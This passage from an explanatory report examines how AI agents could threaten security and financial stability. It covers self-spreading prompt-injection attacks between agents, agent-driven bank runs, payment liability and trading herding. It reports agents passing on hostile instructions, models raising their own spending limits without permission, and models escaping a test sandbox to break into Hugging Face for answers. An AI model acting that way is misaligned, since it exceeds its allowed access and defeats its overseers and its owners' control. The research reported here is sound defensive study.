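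This gap arises because agents that had the message in an ordinary file mostly never brought it up, not because the next agent resisted it. They failed to pass it on in 68% of meetings, compared with 23% for agents that had it in their standing instructions. About 88% of the compromised agents had it in their standing instructions, so the average success rate across both groups was about 50%. Papadopoulos and colleagues explain that an attack with success rate *p* tends to grow if each agent meets more than 1/*p* others. That threshold is about two meetings at the 55% rate for standing instructions and about six at the 17% rate for ordinary files.

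An agent's susceptibility depended heavily on its model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to these attacks. Even when the researchers planted the message in its instructions, it refused to pass the message on and warned the other agent. But more capable models were not always safer, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

Ideas also changed as agents passed them on in their own words. One began as an argument for American technological dominance and, several meetings later, had become a remark about the type of computer the agents were running on. It was still spreading, but it no longer served the purpose of whoever had started it. An attacker who wants money, not just attention, would need the instructions to arrive intact.

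### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

As of December 2026, no self-spreading attack on agents appears to have caused a real-world outbreak. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts on the real Moltbook and found several attempts, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. Ordinary worms, which don't need AI agents to spread, remain a more immediate problem. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud stole programmers' credentials and used them to copy itself into more than 500 packages on npm, the main public store of JavaScript code.

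The absence of outbreaks is only moderate evidence of safety. Personal agents with wide access have been common for less than a year, and a small outbreak could have escaped notice, especially if most of the infected agents showed no signs. But Moltbook brought together tens of thousands of poorly protected agents whose owners had sent them there to read strangers' posts, and some people did try to start an outbreak. If worms spread as easily as the laboratory rates suggest, we would expect to have seen one there.

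Experiments with a local copy of Moltbook help explain why that didn't happen. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that methods that had worked in private conversations failed there. The agents were more suspicious of posts on a social network than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the effect of the hostile ones. A post sometimes took over the first agent that read it, but that agent's own posts didn't spread the attack to others. The exception was a version that relied partly on conventional malware, which spread moderately well, but only on Gemini 3 Flash.

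Zhang and colleagues also expect slower spread outside their laboratory. Real chats contain many other messages, and people who read along may intervene. Some owners change the default settings, and some platforms shorten or filter messages. Real agents are also usually busy. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, compromised agents that had a programming task often kept working on it and didn't pass the message on, while idle agents without instructions were the easiest to compromise. A short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all spread in *Mind Viruses*, although written warnings worked much less well against ClawWorm.

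Attackers may also have had little reason to try self-spreading attacks. On Moltbook, any post can reach any agent, so someone who wants to influence them all can flood the site with automated posts. An attacker who wants the files on one computer needs to compromise only one of the agents running on it. Self-spreading attacks become worthwhile when attackers can't reach the valuable agents directly. In a large firm, for example, the agent that answers customers might be the only one that reads outside messages, while the agent that can release payments talks only to other agents. A hostile instruction would then have to pass through several agents to reach the payment agent.

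Laboratory results could also understate the future danger, because Papadopoulos and colleagues used a fairly simple automated search to write their messages, and determined criminals might do better. The researchers also warn that an established outbreak would be hard to end, because if owners clean up their agents one at a time, the agents still infected can reinfect the clean ones.

The number of contacts may matter more than the success rate. The table below shows *R* for three success rates: the *ClawWorm* average of 63%, the lower *Mind Viruses* rate of 17%, and the 2% that Gray Swan measured for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. Gray Swan did not test self-spreading attacks, so the last row is only an illustration.

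| Chance of success per contact | 1 contact | 5 contacts | 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.63 | 3.2 | 63 |
| 17% | 0.17 | 0.85 | 17 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 2 |

An outbreak could sustain itself among agents that resist 98% of attacks if each had 100 contacts, but not even among the most vulnerable agents if each had only one. Most people's agents probably deal with few other agents today, since electricians, accountants and banks mostly still have people read their mail. But an ordinary mailbox contains hundreds of addresses. If the people behind those addresses also let agents read and answer their messages, a model that is safe enough now could sustain an outbreak without having become any more vulnerable to attack.

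## Bank runs and payments when agents move the money

Agents with access to bank deposits could cause serious trouble even if no one has hijacked them and they are doing exactly what their owners asked. If enough of them move money out of a bank on the same afternoon because it looks unsafe, the bank may fail even if its loans are good.

### How a sound bank can fail

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard theory of bank runs in 1983. A bank promises depositors their money at any time but lends most of it out for years. This works as long as only a few depositors want their money back at once.

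Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors 1 each. It has 20 in cash and has lent out 80, which the borrowers will repay next year with 5% interest. The bank will then have enough to pay everybody. If it needs more cash today, it has to sell the loans quickly for half their value, which brings in at most 40, so it can pay at most 60 people today. The table shows how much each depositor who waits receives if they share equally whatever the bank has left next year.

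| Depositors who withdraw 1 today | What each of the others gets next year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.05 |
| 23 | 1.01 |
| 24 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.70 |
| 60 | Nothing |

A depositor does better to wait if she expects at most 23 others to withdraw, and to try to withdraw if she expects 24 or more. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects calm, nobody withdraws and each depositor ends up with 1.04. If everyone expects a run, all 100 try to withdraw, and 60 get their money while 40 get nothing, even though the bank's loans are as good as before. Even a depositor who knows that a rumour about the bank is false should try to withdraw if she thinks 24 others believe it.

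### What agents would change

Most people are slow to move their money, and banks depend on that. An agent could react to bad news within seconds, at any hour. This speed matters because emergency loans from a central bank take time to arrange. If a central bank lent the bank in the example 90% of the value of its loans, the bank could pay 92 people instead of 60, but somebody would first have to check the loans and transfer the rights to them. The economist Simon Johnson told a US congressional subcommittee in December 2025 that deposits will leave within seconds once AI spots a weakness in a bank, according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing.

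Agents could also react to much weaker signs of trouble than people do. Suppose a customer has $50,000 more in her bank than deposit insurance covers and would lose a fifth of that, $10,000, if the bank failed. If moving the money takes an hour of her time, which she values at $50, it is worthwhile only if the chance of failure exceeds 0.5%. If an agent can move it at a cost of 5 cents, that threshold falls to 1 in 200,000. Real agents would probably wait for a higher chance of failure, because moving an account can cause other problems, such as missed bills, and owners would tire of frequent moves. But their threshold could still be far below a person's.

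The number of depositors who act alike matters most. Say 30 of the bank's 100 depositors have agents, and an ambiguous news story gives each agent a 10% chance of withdrawing its depositor's money. If the agents decide independently, about three depositors leave and the bank pays them from its cash. The chance that 24 leave is practically zero. If all 30 agents run on one model and decide identically, there is a 10% chance that all 30 depositors leave together, which would give the other 70 good reason to follow.

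Phillips (2024), in *The Risks of Generative AI Agents to Financial Services*, was among the first to warn of this herding. In an essay for the newsletter Fintech Takes, Phillips argues that only three or four companies will be able to afford to develop large models, so at least a quarter of agents will respond to news in the same way, and that a bank becomes insolvent if a quarter of its depositors leave at once. This argument assumes that every depositor has an agent. If only one in five has one, a model with a quarter of the market would move 5% of depositors, which most banks could survive. However, different models often make the same mistakes, so the group that leaves together could be larger than any one model's share.

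Agents that act alike can also prevent a run, if they all decide to leave their owners' money in the bank. A good agent might tell its worried owner that a rumour is false, or that insurance covers her whole balance. It is therefore hard to predict whether agents would make runs more common, but it seems much safer to predict that they would make any runs faster.

### Silicon Valley Bank, day by day

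The fastest large bank run so far happened without AI agents. After the stock market closed on Wednesday, March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank in California announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and would try to raise new capital. On Thursday its customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. By Friday morning they had asked for roughly another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank before it could pay. In two days customers had withdrawn or tried to withdraw more than four fifths of the bank's deposits. When Washington Mutual failed in 2008, customers had withdrawn less than $17 billion in about ten days.

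Silicon Valley Bank was unusually vulnerable to a run. Its customers were largely technology start-ups, many with the same investors, who told them to withdraw their money. More than 90% of its deposits were uninsured. The customers behaved much as Phillips expects agents to, because they read the same news, took the same advice and could move millions from a phone.

Thursday's withdrawals come to $70 million a minute if spread over a ten-hour day. If agents had requested the whole $142 billion within ten minutes, the bank would have failed on Thursday morning instead of Friday. The extra day made little difference for this bank because it tried to borrow more from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, on Thursday evening but could not transfer enough collateral in time.

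Those days gave the government time to protect the rest of the banking system. Signature Bank in New York lost about a fifth of its deposits on Friday, and by Sunday evening the government had guaranteed all deposits at both banks. Agents that had just seen one bank fail because of losses on its bonds could search every other bank's accounts for similar losses and move deposits the same morning. The government would then have hours, rather than a weekend, to decide whether to guarantee deposits at many banks at once.

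### Savings that always follow the best rate

Agents could weaken banks even without a panic. Many savers leave their money in accounts that pay little interest because switching is a nuisance. A saver with $20,000 who could earn half a percentage point more elsewhere gives up $100 a year. Phillips imagines Apple offering, for a small fee, to have its assistant Siri find the best rate, open the account and move the money. Many people would presumably accept.

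Suppose a bank has lent out $100 billion in deposits at 5%. It pays savers 1% and spends 2% on staff, branches and other costs, so it earns $2 billion a year. If agents force it to pay savers 3.5%, it loses $500 million a year. It can charge more for new loans, but the old ones may run for decades at the old rate.

Savers would gain $2.5 billion a year, so this mostly transfers money from the bank's shareholders to its customers, which is arguably fair. It would also happen over months or years, giving managers and regulators time to respond. But banks with thin profits have less to fall back on when a fast run starts. Banks that badly need cash also tend to offer the highest rates, so an agent that compares only the rates on insured accounts could move its owner's savings to one of the weakest banks. The owner would have no reason to object, because the deposits are insured.

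US law already treats money that chases interest rates as risky, so it restricts how banks may take *brokered deposits*, which a middleman places with whichever bank pays best. But Phillips points out that agents may not count as brokers under the current definition, and that the law regulates the banks, not the middlemen. A bank can see that a customer has linked her account to an outside app, but often can't tell which program uses the link or what she has told it to do. Phillips concludes that banks may have to assume that the money in any linked account could leave at any moment. They would then need to hold more cash, leaving less for mortgages and business loans.

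### What Barr and the Bank of England reported

Two central banks took up the subject in November 2026. In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a speech given in Milan on November 16, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) warned that agents could notice differences in interest rates or signs of trouble at a bank and move deposits by themselves. He thinks this could cause runs that unfold in minutes, too fast for banks to raise cash in their usual ways or for regulators to step in. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports the same warning. Barr presented this as a possibility, and neither his estimate of minutes nor Johnson's estimate of seconds comes from a measurement.

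Barr also reported that major banks have already found agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts. The banks could not verify that the agents were genuine, that the customers had consented or that the actions matched their instructions. A customer may well have given permission that her bank could not check, and many of these agents were probably working for the account's owner. Charles's *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (2026) and a Hong Kong newspaper report, 信報's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), nevertheless make it sound as if the agents had no permission. Barr did not name the banks, and there seems to be no public count of such attempts.

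Ten days later, the Bank of England published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee watches for threats to the whole British financial system. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee concluded that widespread use of autonomous agents could speed up the movement of deposits and investments and leave less time to respond. It added that this could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended, a point that also follows from Diamond and Dybvig's theory. The committee considers the use of agents in systemically important financial functions limited for now, and it wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

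The committee also examined agents that work for consumers. It noted that some financial firms have restricted outside programs' access to customers' accounts, and that nobody has settled who is accountable or liable, and who must compensate the customer, when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

### How a bank knows who is paying

When someone passes a bank's online identity checks, the bank treats any payment they then order as one the account's owner wants. An agent that has the owner's password and can read her one-time codes passes the same checks, and may then order a payment she never wanted. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two speakers at an industry conference in June 2026 said banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software that acts as the customer.

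How much a bank can check depends on how the agent got its access:

- The owner gives the agent her password. To the bank, the agent looks like the owner, and it can do whatever she can do online.
- The owner links her account through a data company such as Plaid. She approves the link, and it can be limited, for example to reading balances. The bank at least knows that an outside program is involved.
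- The agent prepares the payment and the owner approves it herself. The bank gets her consent to that particular sum and recipient, provided that she reads what she approves.

The German bank Scalable Capital uses a version of the last method. In August 2026 it let customers connect assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to their investment accounts. Customers have to approve every trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money, according to Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. Meta, which launched its personal agent Muse in September, is working with the company Sierra on a standard called Poppy. An agent would use Poppy to identify itself to a firm and obtain its owner's permission. A bank could then identify the agent and its owner, but it still couldn't tell whether the agent had misread the invoice.

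Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's committee expects firms to need a record of which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. For the shop owner's invoice, the record might show that her agent was allowed to pay known suppliers up to £500. The bank could then refuse a £5,000 payment to a stranger, regardless of why the agent requested it.

A limit of this kind protects the owner only if the agent cannot change it. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models were able to raise their own spending limits on Circle cryptocurrency wallets without a person's permission. Agents have already made more than 138 million transactions through x402, a payment system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Many of these payments could be tiny, so the count doesn't measure how much money is at risk.

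### Who bears the loss

In the United States, a 1978 federal law requires banks to refund most electronic payments that a consumer did not authorise, if she reports them promptly. But a payment generally counts as authorised if it was made by someone she gave her card or password to, unless she had already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Congress had people such as relatives in mind, and it is unclear how the rule applies to an AI agent. British banks must also refund unauthorised payments. Since October 2024 they have also had to reimburse most people whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The reimbursement rule does not cover someone who enters the wrong account number by mistake.

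| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The bank sends the money to a different account from the one the agent entered | The bank |
| A thief steals the owner's password from the agent's files and pays himself | Usually the bank, though it may argue that she was careless to give her password to the agent |
| The agent misreads the account number | The owner, unless the recipient returns the money |
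| A forged email persuades the agent to pay a thief | Unsettled, since the fraudster deceived a program and not a person |
| The agent pays the wrong person in cryptocurrency | The owner |

Businesses often have less protection than consumers. The US law does not cover business accounts, so an American shop owner would depend largely on her contract with the bank. She could try to seek compensation from the company that provides the agent, but free software usually comes without a warranty.

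Some US banks have told customers that they won't cover losses if an agent makes a mistake or a hacker takes it over, according to *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026). That will probably discourage some people from giving agents their passwords, but it may not settle every dispute, because American consumers can't waive their rights under the 1978 law. Courts will have to decide what those rights are when the customer gave the agent access.

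Whether banks or customers bear the loss affects financial stability as well as individual fairness. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, earned $15.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so if a shared fault cost its customers $500 million in a day, it could refund them with about three days' profit. A small bank with many affected customers might not survive paying the same amount. If the customers had to bear the loss, the bank would survive the theft itself, but other customers might wonder whether their own money was safe. A mass theft could therefore start a run at a bank whose own systems had worked properly, especially if nobody could say for weeks who would get a refund.

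### Why a run by agents is unlikely for now

In *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, Crosman (2026) reports that experts see technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as obstacles to Muse or any other agent draining people's banks of deposits soon. Inertia is a good reason to doubt such runs in the next year or two, but a poor one in the long run, because agents are meant to save people effort.

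Deposit insurance is a more lasting protection. In the United States it covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. If 80 of the 100 depositors in the example are fully insured and know it, only the other 20 have a reason to run, and the bank can pay them from its cash. Most households' agents should therefore have little reason to join a run. The greater danger comes from agents that manage firms' money, because a company may keep several months of wages in one account and exceed the insured limit. Agents could also reduce this danger. An agent managing $1 million could divide it equally among four banks, so that insurance covered all of it and the owner had no reason to run.

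Limits on transfers can also slow a bank run. Many banks cap how much a customer can send online in a day, and a common type of US transfer is sent in batches that take hours or a day to arrive. Even if an agent decides in a second, the money can't always leave that fast, so a bank that sees orders piling up has some time to find cash. But the limits are looser for large firms, and at Silicon Valley Bank they did not stop $42 billion from leaving in a day.

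At present, the most effective barrier is that many banks don't let agents into customers' accounts. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, said in October 2026 that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to accounts or acting on them. JPMorgan still lets customers share data through approved companies, Hong reports. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026) reports that other US banks have also restricted agents, because they fear unauthorised transactions and disputes over who must pay. Phillips thought it impractical to expect banks to block agents, since letting them in would attract customers. So far he has been wrong about at least some of the largest banks. But a ban works only against agents a bank can recognise, and Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks have detected agents in customers' accounts,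 some of them attempting transactions, in breach of the banks' policies. JPMorgan is also building its own tools, and the competition Phillips expected may only have been delayed.

Agents blocked from making payments could still give advice. Muse can read its users' balances through Plaid. If an agent like it told a million customers of one bank that their money was at risk and showed them how to move it, they could make the transfers themselves in a few minutes, and the bank would see only real customers using their own passwords. Many would ignore the message, but in the example a run becomes worth joining once just 24 people in 100 take part.

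As of December 2026, there is no known case of a bank run caused by agents. But few agents have been able to move large deposits, so we would expect to have seen no runs even if agents were dangerous to banks. The share of uninsured deposits that agents can move without asking anyone would be a more useful measure, though no regulator seems to publish it.

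## Trading agents that react alike, and attacks during market stress

When many investors sell the same shares or bonds at once, they can harm a whole market much as a run by depositors harms a bank. Trading agents, which buy and sell investments for a fund or a private investor, could contribute to this. So could treasury agents, which manage the cash of a bank or company, for example by deciding which payments to make now and which to delay. Both kinds of agents could act sensibly to protect their owners and still make things worse for everyone else.

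### How selling causes more selling

Suppose bad news lowers a company's share price by 10%. Some agents sell to protect their owners from further losses, and because few people are buying, their sales lower the price by another 5%. Other agents see the second drop without knowing its cause and may conclude that somebody knows something worse about the company. So they sell too, and the price falls by another 2.5%, even though the agents haven't communicated and nothing new has happened at the company.

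If every 1% fall triggers enough selling to cause a further fall of *k*%, an initial fall of *s* grows to *s*/(1 − *k*) in total. At *k* = 0.5, a 10% fall becomes 20%. At *k* = 1 or more, the price keeps falling until other buyers arrive or trading stops. If agents instead buy when the price falls and sell when it rises, *k* is negative. For example, if they reverse half of each move, *k* is −0.5 and a 3% fall shrinks to 2%.

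*Artificial Intelligence*, a set of London School of Economics lecture slides (Danielsson, 2026), describes trading agents reacting alike as coordination without communication. When one system withdraws money, prices move, and the others treat the move as information and follow. If the systems keep learning from the market, they also train one another, in a way nobody designed and supervisors may not notice. Danielsson adds that the systems could equally well absorb a shock together.

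### The choice between running and staying

Danielsson says every financial firm faces the same choice when a shock hits. It can run (sell, call in loans and withdraw funding) or stay. He marks the outcomes only as right or wrong, and the reasons in the table explain what that means for the firm.

| | A crisis follows | No crisis follows |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Right: the firm gets out before prices fall further | Wrong: the firm has sold cheaply for no reason |
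| Stay | Wrong: the firm may go bankrupt | Right: the firm keeps its investments and may buy more at a low price |

Suppose an agent can sell an investment now and lose 2% of its value, or hold it and lose nothing if the market recovers but 40% if a crisis follows. To minimize its average loss, the agent should sell once the chance of a crisis exceeds 5%. If it could count on the central bank to prevent the loss in half of all crises, the threshold would rise to 10%. Danielsson argues that official help arrives at human speed, so an AI system that expects none in time is more likely to pull out, and that this makes crises more likely.

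The chance of a crisis also depends on what the other firms do, and firms that pull out late lose the most. Danielsson gives the example of Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021 after borrowing heavily from banks to bet on a few shares. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little. Nomura reacted much later and lost $2.87 billion. Credit Suisse was also slow and lost $5.5 billion.

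The same agent can calm a small shock and worsen a large one because its owner's priorities change. Danielsson estimates that financial firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and care mostly about survival on the remaining day. After a small fall in prices, no firm's survival is in doubt and cheap shares are worth buying. After a large fall, a firm that has borrowed to invest may have to sell to avoid bankruptcy.

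If all agents buy after a fall of less than 8% and sell after a larger one, with the two values of *k* above, they turn a 3% fall into a 2% fall, but a 10% fall into a 20% fall. If half of them didn't sell until a fall reached 15%, their buying would offset the others' selling after a 10% fall, and the fall would stay at 10%. Agents with identical limits therefore look as safe as agents with varied limits during ordinary market movements, and the difference appears only after a large shock.

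Danielsson expects most firms to use the same few models, and he thinks people are more stabilising because they are more varied. He also warns that trust in AI grows during normal times, although AI has little information about rare, extreme events. These arguments are theoretical and don't measure how much firms already let AI decide. The slides describe bank treasuries as among the largest users of AI in banking, but a treasury can use AI to forecast its cash needs without letting it move cash. Few firms in the British regulators' survey let agents trade or start payments.

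### The flash crash of May 2010

Simple trading programs have already shown how quickly automated reactions can build on each other. On May 6, 2010, US share prices were falling because of worries about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the US stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

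High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program responded to the high trading volume by selling more, although there were few real buyers. The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

The exchange's computers then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and buyers began to return. Most shares had recovered by about three o'clock. Before then, some shares in large companies had sold for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. The causes remain disputed. The futures exchange doubted that the selling program was to blame, and US prosecutors later said that a British trader had contributed by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

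Most of the programs seem to have worked as designed. The danger came from how they reacted to each other, as it would with trading agents. But the crash did little lasting harm, because the companies were as valuable as before and investors could see that within minutes. Automated selling can do more damage when investors have a real reason to sell. Danielsson points out that automated selling contributed to the crash of October 19, 1987, when US shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day. In August 2007, funds with the same strategies lost money when they all sold at once.

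Unlike a program that sells a fixed share of trading volume, an agent built on a language model can assess whether a price of one cent makes sense, so it might stop a price collapse instead of adding to it.

### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

*Herding*, or ignoring one's own information to copy other people, can be reasonable. Suppose a share is equally likely to be good or bad, and each trader privately gets a hint that is right 70% of the time. Two traders get good hints and buy. The third gets a bad hint, which cancels out one of the good ones, so there is still a 70% chance that the share is good. If its price hasn't risen yet, she should buy too. Everyone after her should also buy, whatever their hints, so their purchases reveal nothing new. Economists call this an information cascade, and it can go in the wrong direction if just the first two hints are wrong.

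In research for the Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic herding experiment, replacing the original financial professionals with language models. The models followed their private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Information cascades appeared in 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and in about 20% of the professionals'.

This is good evidence that language models don't simply copy a crowd, but weaker evidence that they would keep a market stable. The players in the experiment had private information that could differ. Real agents may read the same news at the same moment, and if they also run on the same model, they can all sell without copying each other. Nagaraj and Lee add that the worst losses are the same whether or not herding is sensible for each agent, because either way the agents fail together.

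The type of AI also matters. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, ECB, 2026) describes a simulated investment fund whose investors decide whether to withdraw their money. The fund fails if the economy is weak enough and survives if it is strong enough, whatever the investors do. In between, it survives if they stay and fails if they all leave. One group of investors used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward. The other used language models.

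All the Q-learning investors took their money out, even when the economy was strong and the fund could have survived a full run. Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose staying pays 1.20 in 95% of cases and nothing in the other 5%, while leaving always pays 1. Staying is better because it pays 1.14 on average. But if the program gives its latest experience a weight of one fifth, a single failure lowers its estimate from 1.14 to 0.91, so it leaves. It then learns nothing more about staying unless it sometimes stays again.

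The language models never left the fund when the economy was strong. In the middle range they were unpredictable, because identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Copies of a model therefore do not always act alike. But when each model received its own imprecise information about the economy, as real agents usually would, the models' beliefs became more similar and they took the same action.

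Q-learning represents the kind of program that already trades. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that trading based on machine learning accounts for 60% to 70% of share trading volume in the United States and other major markets. Most of those programs are not language-model agents with tools, so replacing some of them with such agents might even make runs less likely.

Simulated stock markets give mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a type of experiment where human traders regularly drive prices far above an asset's value before a crash. The models' prices typically stayed near that value, whether the traders all ran on one model or on several. Most models also forecast prices more accurately than people did, although some were much worse than others.

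*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), by contrast, describes AI traders that behaved much like people, and it compares their reasoning when bubbles formed and when they didn't. It suggests that the models learned human habits from the financial stories in their training data. Changing the instructions could make the market steadier, so regulators might require calming instructions. But a widely used instruction that made agents more nervous would presumably be just as effective at making the market less steady.

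How an agent trades may depend more on its owner's instructions than on its model. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a market with dividends and a full list of buy and sell orders, and found that language models consistently followed the strategies he gave them. An agent told to follow price trends would therefore probably keep selling as prices fell. Agents whose owners give them different strategies should trade differently, even if they share a model.

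*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Zheng, 2026) reports a pilot study that compared three trading strategies using hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Programs that followed the crowd caused the most frequent but shortest periods of market stress, while those that tried to manipulate prices caused the fewest but longest. Zheng concludes that regulators should regulate each behaviour differently instead of setting the same trading limits for everyone. A test with three coins can't show whether these results hold in larger markets.

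These experiments are evidence against the simplest version of the fear, that language models herd more than people in all circumstances. But none of them reproduces Danielsson's one day in a thousand, when a firm's survival is at stake and everybody knows it.

### Cautious agents and stuck payments

Treasury agents could cause trouble by delaying payments. Banks send each other large payments through systems that settle each one immediately and in full, such as Fedwire in the United States. A bank needs cash to make its payments but can reuse whatever it receives from others, so it often benefits from waiting for incoming payments before sending its own.

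*AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could manage cash for payments. In one case the model had $10 and two payments of $1 to make, and an urgent payment of $10 might come next. It held back the small payments so that it could make the urgent one if it came. In other cases it took account of money it expected to receive and set aside less cash at the start. Its answers stayed consistent when the researchers changed the amounts and probabilities, but varied slightly between runs as the tasks became more complicated. When a payment looked abnormal, an agent built on a later OpenAI model left the decision to a person.

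Aldasoro and Desai conclude that general AI models could automate routine cash management, but they tested one agent at a time and left dealings between agents to later research. Suppose bank A owes B $10, B owes C $10 and C owes A $10. If each bank's agent waits for its incoming payment before it pays, nobody pays, even though passing $10 around the circle would settle every debt. Human cash managers can cause this gridlock too, but they can call each other and agree who goes first.

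BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) studies how such agents behave as a group, in this case as investors. BIS announced it in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project puts AI agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. The central banks want to know how the agents interpret information and what makes their decisions more or less alike. According to a BIS summary, they also plan to examine whether the agents amplify stress and whether the agents' behaviour can be changed. They have not yet published any results.

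Members of parliament accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. In a letter they published in April, the Bank rejected the charge and described tests for herding by agents, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports.

### When an attack meets a shortage of cash

Danielsson uses the term *double coincidence* for an attack that strikes while the financial system is already under stress. On a calm day, a cyberattack that stops a bank's payments for a few hours is expensive and embarrassing, but other banks lend to it and wait. His examples of stressed days are March 16, 2020, when investors were desperate for cash at the start of the pandemic, and October 1, 2008, soon after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. On such a day, the same attack could turn a shortage of cash into a crisis.

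An attack does more harm in a crisis largely because of how others interpret a missing payment. On a calm day they suspect a computer fault, but in a crisis they suspect that the bank has run out of money, so they hold on to their own cash. Banks that were counting on that cash may then miss payments too. The people who would normally reassure everyone are already busy with the crisis. If the attack has also damaged the payment system, emergency loans from the central bank may not reach the banks that need them.

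Agents could make this faster. A treasury agent might stop paying a bank within seconds of a missed payment, before anyone at that bank has found the fault. An attack on the agents could also cause the missed payments. But agents might equally help if they could tell a computer fault from a shortage of money, for instance by checking a reliable public notice from the payment system.

Attackers can wait for market stress, which is easy to observe, and Danielsson expects governments in particular to have the patience to do so. Attackers could also create stress, for example by spreading a false report that a bank is failing. If one serious attack a year came on a random day instead, and markets were under severe stress on ten days a year, the two would coincide only about once in 37 years. Danielsson concludes that authorities should prepare for an attack at the worst moment instead of an average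 one, and that surviving many attacks on calm days can give them false confidence.

An attack might not need a human attacker. Danielsson describes a July 2026 test of AI models' hacking abilities in which two OpenAI models escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test's answers. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, but nobody directed the break-in or chose its timing.

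The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in May 2026 that cyberattacks could themselves cause financial stress. It said extreme losses from attacks could strain banks' funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets, according to Yellow's *Lagarde Urges Nuclear-Style AI Treaty After 109-Bank ECB Test*. The IMF also concluded that AI can help attackers get into banks' systems faster than the banks can fix the weaknesses.

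Shared suppliers could cause many banks to suffer such losses at the same time, a point the Bank of England also takes from the IMF's analysis. As with agents that share a model, each bank's own risk may be no higher than if the attacks were unrelated, so a bank that looks only at its own risk has no reason to notice the danger.

### What the authorities expect, and why

The Bank of England's July 2026 report describes cyberattacks as the most immediate danger from advanced AI and supports this with test results. Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve a software puzzle that would take a human expert about 12 hours. The best models of that spring, which newer ones have since overtaken, also completed simulated attacks on two small company networks. Those networks had no active defenders, so the tests don't show that AI can reliably break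 into a large bank.

The Bank set out three possible futures. In the best one, defenders stay ahead of attackers, but constant urgent software repairs still cause mistakes and outages. In the middle one, large firms protect themselves well, and the danger comes from suppliers they share. In the worst one, known weaknesses pile up faster than anyone can fix them, and attackers use the same ones against many firms at once. The Bank did not present any of these as a forecast, but its deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, said in a speech that authorities should now consider it more likely that several firms will be disrupted at once (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*).

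The Bank's evidence on trading agents is more reassuring. Drawing on accounts from people who work in the markets, it found that trading firms use autonomous AI mainly for research, programming help and similar low-risk work, not for fully autonomous trading. One obstacle to autonomous trading is that firms struggle to predict what AI systems will do and to keep them within limits as markets change. Breeden warned that firms' use of AI could change quickly and that, if agents responded alike to the same events, they could make prices swing more in a crisis. She suggested safeguards such as an automatic halt to trading.

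Tobias Adrian of the IMF, speaking at the same conference, worried more about markets where trading is slow and buyers are scarce. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian (2026) argues that fast automated trading could spread to these markets from the big stock exchanges, and that the safeguards that have contained trouble on exchanges may work less well in private markets. He adds that agents trading with each other might learn to collude, and that regulators might struggle to detect it.

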